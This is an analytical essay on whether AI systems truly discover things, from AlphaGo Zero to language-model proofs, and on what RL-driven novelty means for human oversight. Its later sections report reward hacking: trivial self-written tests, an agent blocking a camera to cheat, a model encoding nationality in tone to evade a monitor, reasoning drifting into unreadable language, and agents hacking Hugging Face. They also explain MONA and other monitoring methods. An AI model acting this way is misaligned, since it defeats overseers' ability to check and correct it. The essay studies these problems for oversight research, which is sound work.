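Some of these marks were close calls. AlphaGo Zero's row covers its openings as a whole because nobody checked its new corner variation separately and professionals learned from several related engines. AlphaZero's chess concepts have no independent check because AlphaZero supplied the answers that counted as correct, and the test of their novelty used AlphaZero's own network. AlphaTensor passes 5b because of an experiment on 49-multiplication methods rather than on its record-setting ones. AlphaProof's makers compared extra training with extra search, but they gave the training far more computing power.

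DeepSeek-R1-Zero is not graded on the fourth question, although smaller models of its kind did badly on it because their base models caught up when given a few hundred tries. The Riemann and spanning tree results pass the second question because nobody had published a solution that a model could have copied. The pass applies only to the finished results, since many of their pieces were surely in the training text. For Navier–Stokes, outsiders can't check OpenAI's assurance that unpublished drafts played no part.

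### Closed worlds and open problems

Programs that play games do well in column 5a, where the language models have no marks. This test is possible because games are narrow and have fixed rules, a feature Halina (2021) points to in *Insightful artificial intelligence*. AlphaGo works only on a 19 by 19 board with one set of rules. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets extra points. A human player can adjust to that quickly, but AlphaGo could not play it successfully. AlphaZero can learn several games, but it has to train from scratch for each one.

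In a closed world, the rules are enough to score a program's play, so researchers can remove the human games and still have a working system. A language model trained without human text could not parse the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. AlphaGo Zero was such convincing evidence because it trained without human games, and researchers cannot repeat that experiment on the systems that solved the open problems.

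The letter language allows every test because its makers wrote all its rules, but for the same reason nothing in it could surprise them. AlphaTensor avoids this trade-off better than any other case. It played a closed game, but each solution is a method of multiplying matrices that anyone can use outside the game. However, few open problems can be posed as a game that small.

For language models, a partial substitute is to train on text from before a certain date and test on later discoveries. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) considers this better evidence than the rediscovery of known results, though hints of the answer can still leak in. It ranks a test on an unsolved problem higher still, provided researchers record the question, the available information, the system's set-up and the human contributions before anyone knows the result. Such a record would have made OpenAI's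 Navier–Stokes effort much easier to interpret. But even a test on an unsolved problem removes only the answer from the training text, not the human methods that lead to it.

### How each question can mislead

An independent check can mislead when a system produces many candidates and few are true. *NOVA* (2026) treats discovery as a loop in which a model proposes results, a verifier accepts some, and the model retrains on those. Suppose the verifier accepts every true result and 1% of the false ones. If one candidate in ten is true, 1,000 candidates yield 100 true results and 9 false ones. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only one candidate in a thousand is true, the same verifier accepts one true result and about ten false ones. This hardly matters for formal proofs, because Lean makes so few errors, but it matters more for AlphaZero's concept vectors, some of which would fit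 the chosen positions by chance. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) adds that errors compound when other systems build on unchecked results.

A crow named Betty illustrates the trouble with the second question. Halina recounts that Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, despite having no experience with wire. Researchers thought she might have understood how hooks work. Later studies found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild, so she may have inherited the skill rather than worked it out. A pretrained model also starts with a great deal of knowledge from its training data. In *Agent-Driven Corpus Linguistics* (2026), a language model with access to a collection of texts reported that the word "utterly" mostly accompanies negative words. A model without the texts also identified that tendency, and only the exact figure, 80%, depended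 on the data. The study proposes planting artificial patterns in the texts to test whether the model can find patterns it could not have remembered.

Searches of the human record are often too narrow. Early in 2026 an AI system solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on its own, and Tao reported that, as far as anyone knew, the solution was not in the literature. According to Tao, the mathematician Carl Pomerance then wrote a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve it. A search for the problem's statement could not have revealed this, because nobody had explicitly addressed the problem before. Searches therefore have to cover methods as well as results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes extending them to preprints, patents, databases and every source the model could consult.

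People easily mistake a low probability for merit, as the early praise for Lee Sedol's move 78 shows.

Removing a component from a system shows whether that system needed it, but another method may reach the same result without it. AlphaTensor depended on reinforcement learning, yet Kauers and Moosbauer matched its most famous record without a neural network.

A real discovery can fail on the sixth question. According to Physics World, the mathematician David Bessis argues that people cannot always follow proofs that Lean can verify, and so may lose the insight a proof normally brings. People could remain unable to follow the Riemann proof for years.

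### The objection that people recombine too

Sceptics sometimes dismiss all machine discoveries with a single argument. Knell, a professor emeritus who studies innovation, writes that "AI does not create; it reorganizes." He argues that anything a system makes from human material is limited by the past.

Human discoveries also combine existing ideas, so a standard that disqualifies AlphaTensor for recombination would disqualify Einstein too. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, cites a study by the philosopher Paul Thagard of 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, which found that all of them were combinations of existing ideas. Simonton includes discoveries that Boden would call transformational, such as Einstein's special theory of relativity. Economists have long held a similar view of innovation. *The Variance Paradox* (2025) traces it to Joseph Schumpeter,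 who attributed economic progress to "new combinations", and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) uses it as the basis for a model of research in which AI helps most with combining distant fields.

This defeats the sceptic's argument as Knell states it, but leaves open whether any particular system discovered something. A result of 200 out of 200 suggests that the test could hardly have come out otherwise, since bad ideas and plain copies are also made of known pieces. Being made of known pieces is therefore a poor test of discovery.

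A philosopher could instead require a kind of novelty that recombination cannot produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), Carl Hausman held that a truly creative product cannot be predicted from earlier events or explained by them, even in principle. A computer program would fail this test, and so would people if their thoughts have causes. Maria Kronfeldner replies that creativity rules out only certain kinds of cause, above all copying. Newton's calculus was original although Leibniz also invented it, because neither copied the other.

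Kronfeldner's criterion works well for machines because it concerns how a result came about, as do the second and fifth questions. By her criterion, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human joseki without copying them, while a language model that recites a forgotten proof is copying, even if the proof surprises every living mathematician. Kronfeldner also requires spontaneity, meaning that the creator did not foresee the result or follow a routine to reach it. It is less clear what that would mean for a program.

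Other philosophers think the difference depends on the creator's agency or experience. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that generative AI produces genuinely new things but denies that it has the agency that creativity requires. Nanay, in *An experiential account of creativity*, argues that creative thinking differs from other thinking in how the thinker experiences it, whether or not it recombines old ideas. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes such views from those that judge only the product. Either philosopher could be right about the word "creative" without changing any mark in the table, because whether 47 multiplications are enough, for example, does not depend on what AlphaTensor experienced.

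### Degrees of novelty

If everything is recombination, some recombinations are still much more novel than others. Simonton proposes a formula for how creative an idea is for the person who has it:

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start, $u$ is how useful it is, and $v$ is how far the person already knew that it would work. All three run from 0 to 1. In Simonton's example, an idea with $p = 0.2$, $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.5$ scores $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.32$. Because the factors multiply, an idea that cannot work, such as an ingenious perpetual motion machine, scores zero however unlikely it was to come to mind.

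Scoring an idea's originality as one minus its probability is too coarse for machine discoveries. An idea with a chance of one in 10,000 scores 0.9999 and an idea with a chance of one in $10^{15}$ scores practically 1, although the first would probably turn up in a long afternoon of sampling and the second would never turn up without guidance.

Novelty can also be measured by distance from human sources. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) used a numerical measure of text similarity to compare 627 clauses proposed by AI agents with human constitutions and with law on digital rights and AI. Some clauses were far from any constitution but close to existing digital-rights law, so comparing them only with constitutions would have overstated their novelty. Distance is also weak evidence of quality. Chan and Schunn (2015) reviewed laboratory studies in which people combined ideas. In two of them,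 more distant combinations led to worse ideas, and a third found no significant effect.

### The cost of reaching a result

A more useful measure is how much searching it takes to get from the known pieces to the result. Suppose a proof applies five lemmas from a library of 1,000 in a particular order. There are $1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences. A mathematician who can narrow each choice to ten plausible lemmas has only $10^5$ to try. The mathematician will find the proof and a blind search will not, even though the proof is a recombination of known lemmas in both cases.

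This measure also better describes what reinforcement learning does. In the letter language, the hardest problems were out of the pretrained model's practical reach, but after reinforcement learning it could solve some of them within 16 tries. The rules were the same, but the model needed far fewer tries to combine them successfully. Once we know how many tries it needed before and after training, whether to call the change sharpening or discovery is largely a choice of words.

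How much search a result takes depends on who is searching. In April 2026 an amateur, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a sixty-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. In *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao told Scientific American that the people who had tried it all "made a slight wrong turn at move one", and that the problem was maybe easier than expected. So sixty years without a solution is poor evidence that a problem requires a lot of search. Halina describes a similar block in Go, where proverbs such as the one against the second line help people learn but also make some good moves hard to see. A system without such habits can find these results with little search.

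Two recent methods try to measure something like cost in formal proofs. Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, scores how unexpected a proof's ingredients are. For each theorem, the program finds similar theorems in an earlier version of Mathlib, the main shared library of results in Lean. It uses their proofs to estimate how likely each family of earlier results was to appear, then calculates

$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl[-\log q(f_i)\bigr]$$

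where $f_i$ is a family of results the proof uses, $w_i$ is its weight and $q(f_i)$ is the estimated probability. A family with a probability of one half adds 0.69 times its weight, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 times its weight. Using an older library guards against hindsight, because a route that is standard today may have been surprising when someone first took it.

Somani asked topologists which of two proofs took the less standard route. The score agreed with the majority of three experts on 53 of 76 pairs, where guessing would give about 38. A language model agreed on 60, though its lead over the score could be chance. Somani says the score misses unexpected connections between familiar families. That is a serious gap here because AlphaZero's chess concepts seem to consist of new connections between familiar ideas.

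Das and Banerjee (2026), in *Proof Perplexity*, measure difficulty more directly. They took Claude's proof that more than two-thirds of the zeta function's relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and divided it into 2,399 parts. For each part, they estimated how easily an automated prover could rebuild it from Mathlib and the earlier parts, and measured how closely its structure resembled anything in Mathlib. A part counts as surprising if it is hard to rebuild or if its structure barely resembles anything there.

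By this standard about 96% of the proof, weighted by size, was highly surprising, which is far too high to be a measure of new ideas. One of the parts with the maximum score was an inequality that John von Neumann proved in 1937, and it scored so high only because it was not yet in Mathlib. Das and Banerjee acknowledge the problem and say that the figure shows only how much a prover could not recover from Mathlib. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) also points out that a trivial theorem that any automatic prover could handle looks new if the library lacks it.

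The most interesting part of the proof is an inequality that limits how many large eigenvalues a certain kind of matrix can have. Anthropic identifies it as the new idea in its report. The prover recovered it easily, with a score of 0.91 out of 1, but its structure resembled almost nothing in the library. The easy recovery is less surprising given that the prover already had the statement to be proved. Much of the difficulty of a discovery lies in thinking of the right statement, which this method doesn't measure.

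A better estimate would come from giving a system only the final problem and the knowledge available at the time, then counting the attempts it needs. The count would still depend on the system, its tools and the list of known pieces, so it would be meaningful only if all three were specified.

### What a difference of degree can still settle

Even if novelty is a matter of degree, there is usually a definite answer to whether a system copied a particular result, though people outside the company may have no way to find it out. Researchers can also test whether reinforcement learning made a result easier to reach by counting the attempts the same model needs before and after training.

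The effort a result requires also affects whether people would soon have reached it themselves. In 2026 an AI system disproved Erdős's eighty-year-old unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. The Mathematical Association of America's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem* attributes the success to the system's working on the assumption that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. A determined specialist might have done the same, and according to the account, a graduate student who had would now be a celebrity. The strange code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture surprised even a leading specialist, so people would probably have needed much more effort to find that proof.

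No case in the table has yet been shown to contain new parts, the strictest kind of novelty. The Unique Games code would be a good test case, because specialists could list the codes they already knew and try to build the new one from them.

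## What the distinction changes for human oversight

If reinforcement learning only makes known methods more reliable, an expert with enough time can judge whether an AI system's work is correct and acceptable by checking each step, because every step is of a familiar kind. Developers can also forecast what training will bring out by sampling the base model many times, since it should already succeed occasionally. Both approaches fail if training builds methods that nobody has seen, because the expert has nothing to compare the steps with and the base model may never produce the method in any practical number of tries.

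### Forecasting from the base model

Suppose a developer wants to know whether further training could teach a model to find security flaws in software. The developer gives the base model the same task 1,000 times, and it fails every time. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per try would fail that often only about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. This test measures the base model well but poorly predicts what it could do after further training. In the letter language, the pretrained model also failed every time at the hardest problems, but it could solve some of them after reinforcement learning.

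Developers could instead track a model's accuracy on single steps during training. In the experiments with invented arithmetic, the product of those accuracies was a good predictor of success on whole problems. But developers can only test steps that someone has listed, so this method can forecast new combinations of known steps and will miss anything that involves an unknown step.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, used a forecast that takes less effort, the base model's accuracy before training. They gave three small base models grade-school word problems. After answering, all three models went on to invent and answer further questions. Only the last answer counted, so a model could answer correctly at first and still be marked wrong. When correct first answers were also counted, Qwen was already right 61% of the time, and reinforcement learning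 raised this to 79%. About two-thirds of its measured gain came from learning to stop. Llama went from 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, which Sullivan and Koller call a clear sign that those two discovered new behaviour.

Accuracy on one try can show that a base model has an ability, but a low score doesn't rule the ability out. A model that answers 8% of problems correctly on one try might solve many more of them in 256 tries, as other base models did in the pass@k experiments.

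### An unfamiliar action with a high reward

A program that schedules hospital appointments and earns reward for shorter waiting times might start sending some patients to a clinic across town, which no human scheduler has ever done. Suppose recorded waiting times then fall. The program may have found spare capacity that everyone had missed. It may have made a mistake in a week when waiting times happened to fall anyway. Or the figures may leave out patients at the other clinic, in which case the program is exploiting a gap in its reward. In all three cases, a reviewer sees the same unusual action followed by a drop in recorded waiting times.

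Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, illustrate this point with move 37, which commentators at first took for a possible blunder. The reward in Go is exactly what the designers want, so a move that reliably leads to wins is a good move. But when the reward might be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be a real discovery or a bad strategy that the reward overrates. They doubt that people can always tell which, or even notice that they need to ask.

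Reinforcement learning finds exploits by the same process that it uses to find good moves. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a programming problem. One solves it, three pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, and the other twelve fail. Under DeepSeek's training method, GRPO, all four rewarded answers get the same score. Because three of them use the exploit, training initially strengthens the exploit more than the solution.

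An exploit can count as a discovery by most of the six questions used to compare the cases. It may be absent from the training data, very unlikely to come from an imitator and impossible to find without reinforcement learning, and other systems may be able to reuse it. Only checking whether the result is what people wanted would rule it out.

Checking every step may not reveal an exploit either. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish cheating in a single step from cheating that requires at least two steps together. Unlike a proof, which is correct if each step is valid, a plan can be harmful even if each step looks harmless. An expert may therefore miss a dangerous plan made up entirely of familiar actions.

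### Checking results and helping the reviewer

The easiest response is to check the result and ignore the method. In Go, for example, the rules determine who won, however the system chose its moves. Such checks work because the result is complete when the check runs and the system cannot change the checker.

Results that take years to appear are much harder to check. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the example of a trading system that makes steady small gains while building up exposure to a rare, catastrophic loss. If the chance of ruin is 1% each month, the system has a 79% chance of getting through its first two years with an excellent record. Waiting longer gives better evidence, but people's money stays at risk in the meantime.

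Another response is to teach reviewers what the system knows, as the study with four chess grandmasters tried to do. This takes a lot of expert time. Researchers first have to find a concept inside the network and collect examples of it, and they can teach only what a person can learn. Reviewers also need to learn the concept before they make a decision that depends on it, which is difficult when the system's next unfamiliar action may rest on a different concept.

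AI systems can also help the reviewer, for instance by looking for consequences that a person would miss. Farquhar and colleagues describe this help as widening the range of strategies that experts understand, but they argue that every such method proposed so far works only up to a point. The reviewer has to trust the helper, which may have the same weakness as the system it is checking. The loop attack on KataGo also beat several other leading Go engines, so checking KataGo's moves with one of those engines might not have exposed the danger.

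A helper can also give an accurate answer to the wrong question. Farquhar and colleagues consider asking a prediction market how much reward an action will lead to. Traders might spot that the action sets up an exploit, correctly predict a high reward, and have no reason to mention that nobody would want the exploit.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reviewer might find the explanation for an unfamiliar action in that reasoning. This works only if the reviewer can follow the reasoning and it affects the answer.

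Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested both conditions. To measure whether the text affects the answer, they cut it off after each token and made the model answer at once:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} D(p_k,\, p_T)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and $p_k$ is the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ tokens. $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its final answer a probability of 90% from the first word onwards, the importance is 0, because the reasoning didn't change the probability. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, the importance is about 0.18.

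Researchers tested whether a reader can follow a model's reasoning by deleting the answer and giving the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the second model reaches the same answer both times, the reasoning is sufficient on its own.

Researchers trained a Qwen model with three billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding it only for its answers. Importance fell on 19 of the 40, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18, importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was in effect fixed before it started to write.

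Both measures probably ended low on some puzzles because the model didn't need to reason to solve them. On puzzles where both ended below 0.15, a copy that Yu and colleagues trained to answer immediately did as well or slightly better. On the other puzzles, training with reasoning beat training without it by 18 percentage points. Both measures also rose reliably on puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. This is somewhat reassuring about hard tasks, where a model depends more on what it writes. But a reviewer can't tell just by reading a plausible explanation whether it influenced the answer.

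Yu and colleagues found two ways to keep a model's reasoning useful to a reader without reducing accuracy, at least for small models on puzzles. On eight kinds of puzzle where the reasoning had become almost irrelevant, they first trained the model to imitate 64 explanations written by a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, importance was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and accuracy improved. In other runs, they added importance or sufficiency to the reward, which raised both. A model could have raised sufficiency just by restating the question in its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such restatements.

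### Reasoning that drifts from ordinary language

Sullivan and Koller prove that rewarding a model for its final answer puts no limit on how far its reasoning text can drift from ordinary human language. Imitation training does limit this drift, because the model learns to match human text. Their experiment examines whether the drift that the proof allows occurs in practice.

Researchers trained each of the three base models five times with reinforcement learning and five times by having it imitate written solutions. They then showed other language models the beginning of a solution, without the question, and asked them to guess the final answer. In one example, a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. A negative number in the table means solutions from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than those from imitation.

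| Base model | Other models as readers | Separately trained copies as readers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Llama's and Gemma's language drifted. Qwen mostly had to learn when to stop, and its language did not drift. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behaviour and that sharpening existing behaviour does not change the language. If so, written reasoning would become least readable on the tasks where reviewers most need it. But the evidence is weak, because Qwen is the only example of sharpening and differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy.

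Copies of Llama trained by reinforcement from the same weights and on the same problems had more trouble following one another than copies trained by imitation did. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction, so a reviewer who uses an AI helper can't assume that a copy from another run will be a good interpreter.

Larger systems have shown stronger signs of drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty for this made the text more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage of GPT-5's internal reasoning that includes the line "Ear illusions." They cite Jose (2025), who found that deleting illegible passages from frontier models' reasoning made the answers considerably worse, so the passages were evidently useful to the models even though people couldn't read them.

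Sullivan and Koller go further and prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. This sounds like proof that readable reasoning must cost performance, but their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. Suppose that after a certain piece of reasoning, people give the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. A model writes exactly the same reasoning but answers correctly with probability $q$. Its drift is

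$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{q} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{1-q}$$

This is 2.1 when $q$ is 99.9% and 4.9 when $q$ is 99.9999%, and it grows without limit as the model approaches certainty. The model has drifted without changing a word of its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the same words now lead to different answers, their meaning must have changed. That may be true when human reasoning leads to the wrong answer, but a model that only makes fewer arithmetic errors hasn't changed what any word means. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much a model must give up to keep its reasoning readable, and Yu and colleagues' results suggest that it sometimes gives up almost nothing.

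According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Rewarding only what a person can endorse in advance

The responses so far try to help people keep up with what a system learns. Farquhar and colleagues propose to restrict what it learns instead. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, changes which rewards count towards an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it:

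$$r(s_i, a_i) + \text{expected later rewards}$$

where $r(s_i,a_i)$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$. MONA removes the later rewards and puts a person's judgement in their place:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what it leads to. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

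One test of MONA uses a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 6 moves and the cheating route takes 15, their rewards are 0.94 and 1.85. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the blocking move with the rewards that come later. Under MONA, that move receives only −0.01 plus the overseer's approval, and the overseer sees no point in putting a box there.

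Heath reports the results from data that the original researchers released, and adds a trial in which simple trained classifiers replace the perfect overseer.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from a pilot with 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent had learned so little that it rarely cheated or succeeded, as Heath acknowledges. The middle row is limited because Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from the best honest solution, so their overseer already knew how to do the task, unlike real overseers of a superhuman system.

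The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and less perfect approval. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained in the ordinary way had learned to write one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on tests it had not written.

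In the other experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while an applicant's finances indicated that decision 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

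Ordinary training took the model above 0.4, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had encoded nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model stayed near 0.4, and the swap made no difference. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still encoded it in tone instead of stating it, so the monitor's penalty probably didn't cause this behaviour.

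MONA stops working if approval depends on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals came back. MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Designers have to keep the steps small enough for a reviewer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system.

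MONA's main drawback is that it can miss discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues write that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA. It would probably have missed the early 3-3 invasion too, although the move's logic turned out to be easy to explain. Letting the system argue for an action before the overseer rates it might save ideas of this kind, but it also rewards the system for being persuasive.

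A system trained with MONA can do more than copy people, because recognising a good plan is often easier than coming up with one. If the approval it is trained on accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that the systems of the time didn't need MONA, since people could still detect and correct most cheating. Systems have become much more capable since then, and Sullivan and Koller point to recent security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

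### How far to go beyond human methods

Silver and Sutton want systems to move beyond human methods. They object to rewards based on what people expect of an action before its consequences are known, and MONA's approval is such a reward. They also put little weight on keeping reasoning readable. "More efficient mechanisms of thought surely exist, using non-human languages," they write, as quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*.

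Silver now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this. It trains agents without human data and looks for "non-human strategies" for problems that people can't yet solve, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investor Sequoia Capital. Such a system would have no text-trained base model to sample for a forecast, and nothing would lead it to reason in English, so reviewers would have to rely almost entirely on results.

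Silver and Sutton do leave people a role in setting the goals. They suggest that a person's broad objective could determine which measurements serve as rewards, so that a little human guidance directs a great deal of independent learning. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, objects that they don't explain how this would work, for example which measurement should take priority when two conflict. In the hospital program, if waiting times improved while patients' health got worse, the rewards would reflect the decline only if someone had chosen to measure health as well.

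Developers who want a model to stay closer to human methods often penalize it for how far its probabilities move from those of the starting model. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this distance isn't directly related to danger. Changing "copy the files" to "delete the files" barely affects the probabilities of a long response, while a harmless change of style throughout could affect them a lot. MONA's restriction targets danger more directly, because it depends on whether a person can see why an action would help.

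The case for Silver and Sutton's approach is strongest where results can be fully checked. Requiring mathematicians to endorse every step in advance would have prevented some proofs and added little safety, since Lean rejects invalid proofs anyway. Restrictions are most justified where the system can influence its own evaluation or where harm appears late.

AlphaTensor could search freely because the methods it found had no effect until someone checked them and decided to use them. The kind of agent Silver and Sutton propose, which learns by acting in the world, affects people before anyone can review what it tried.
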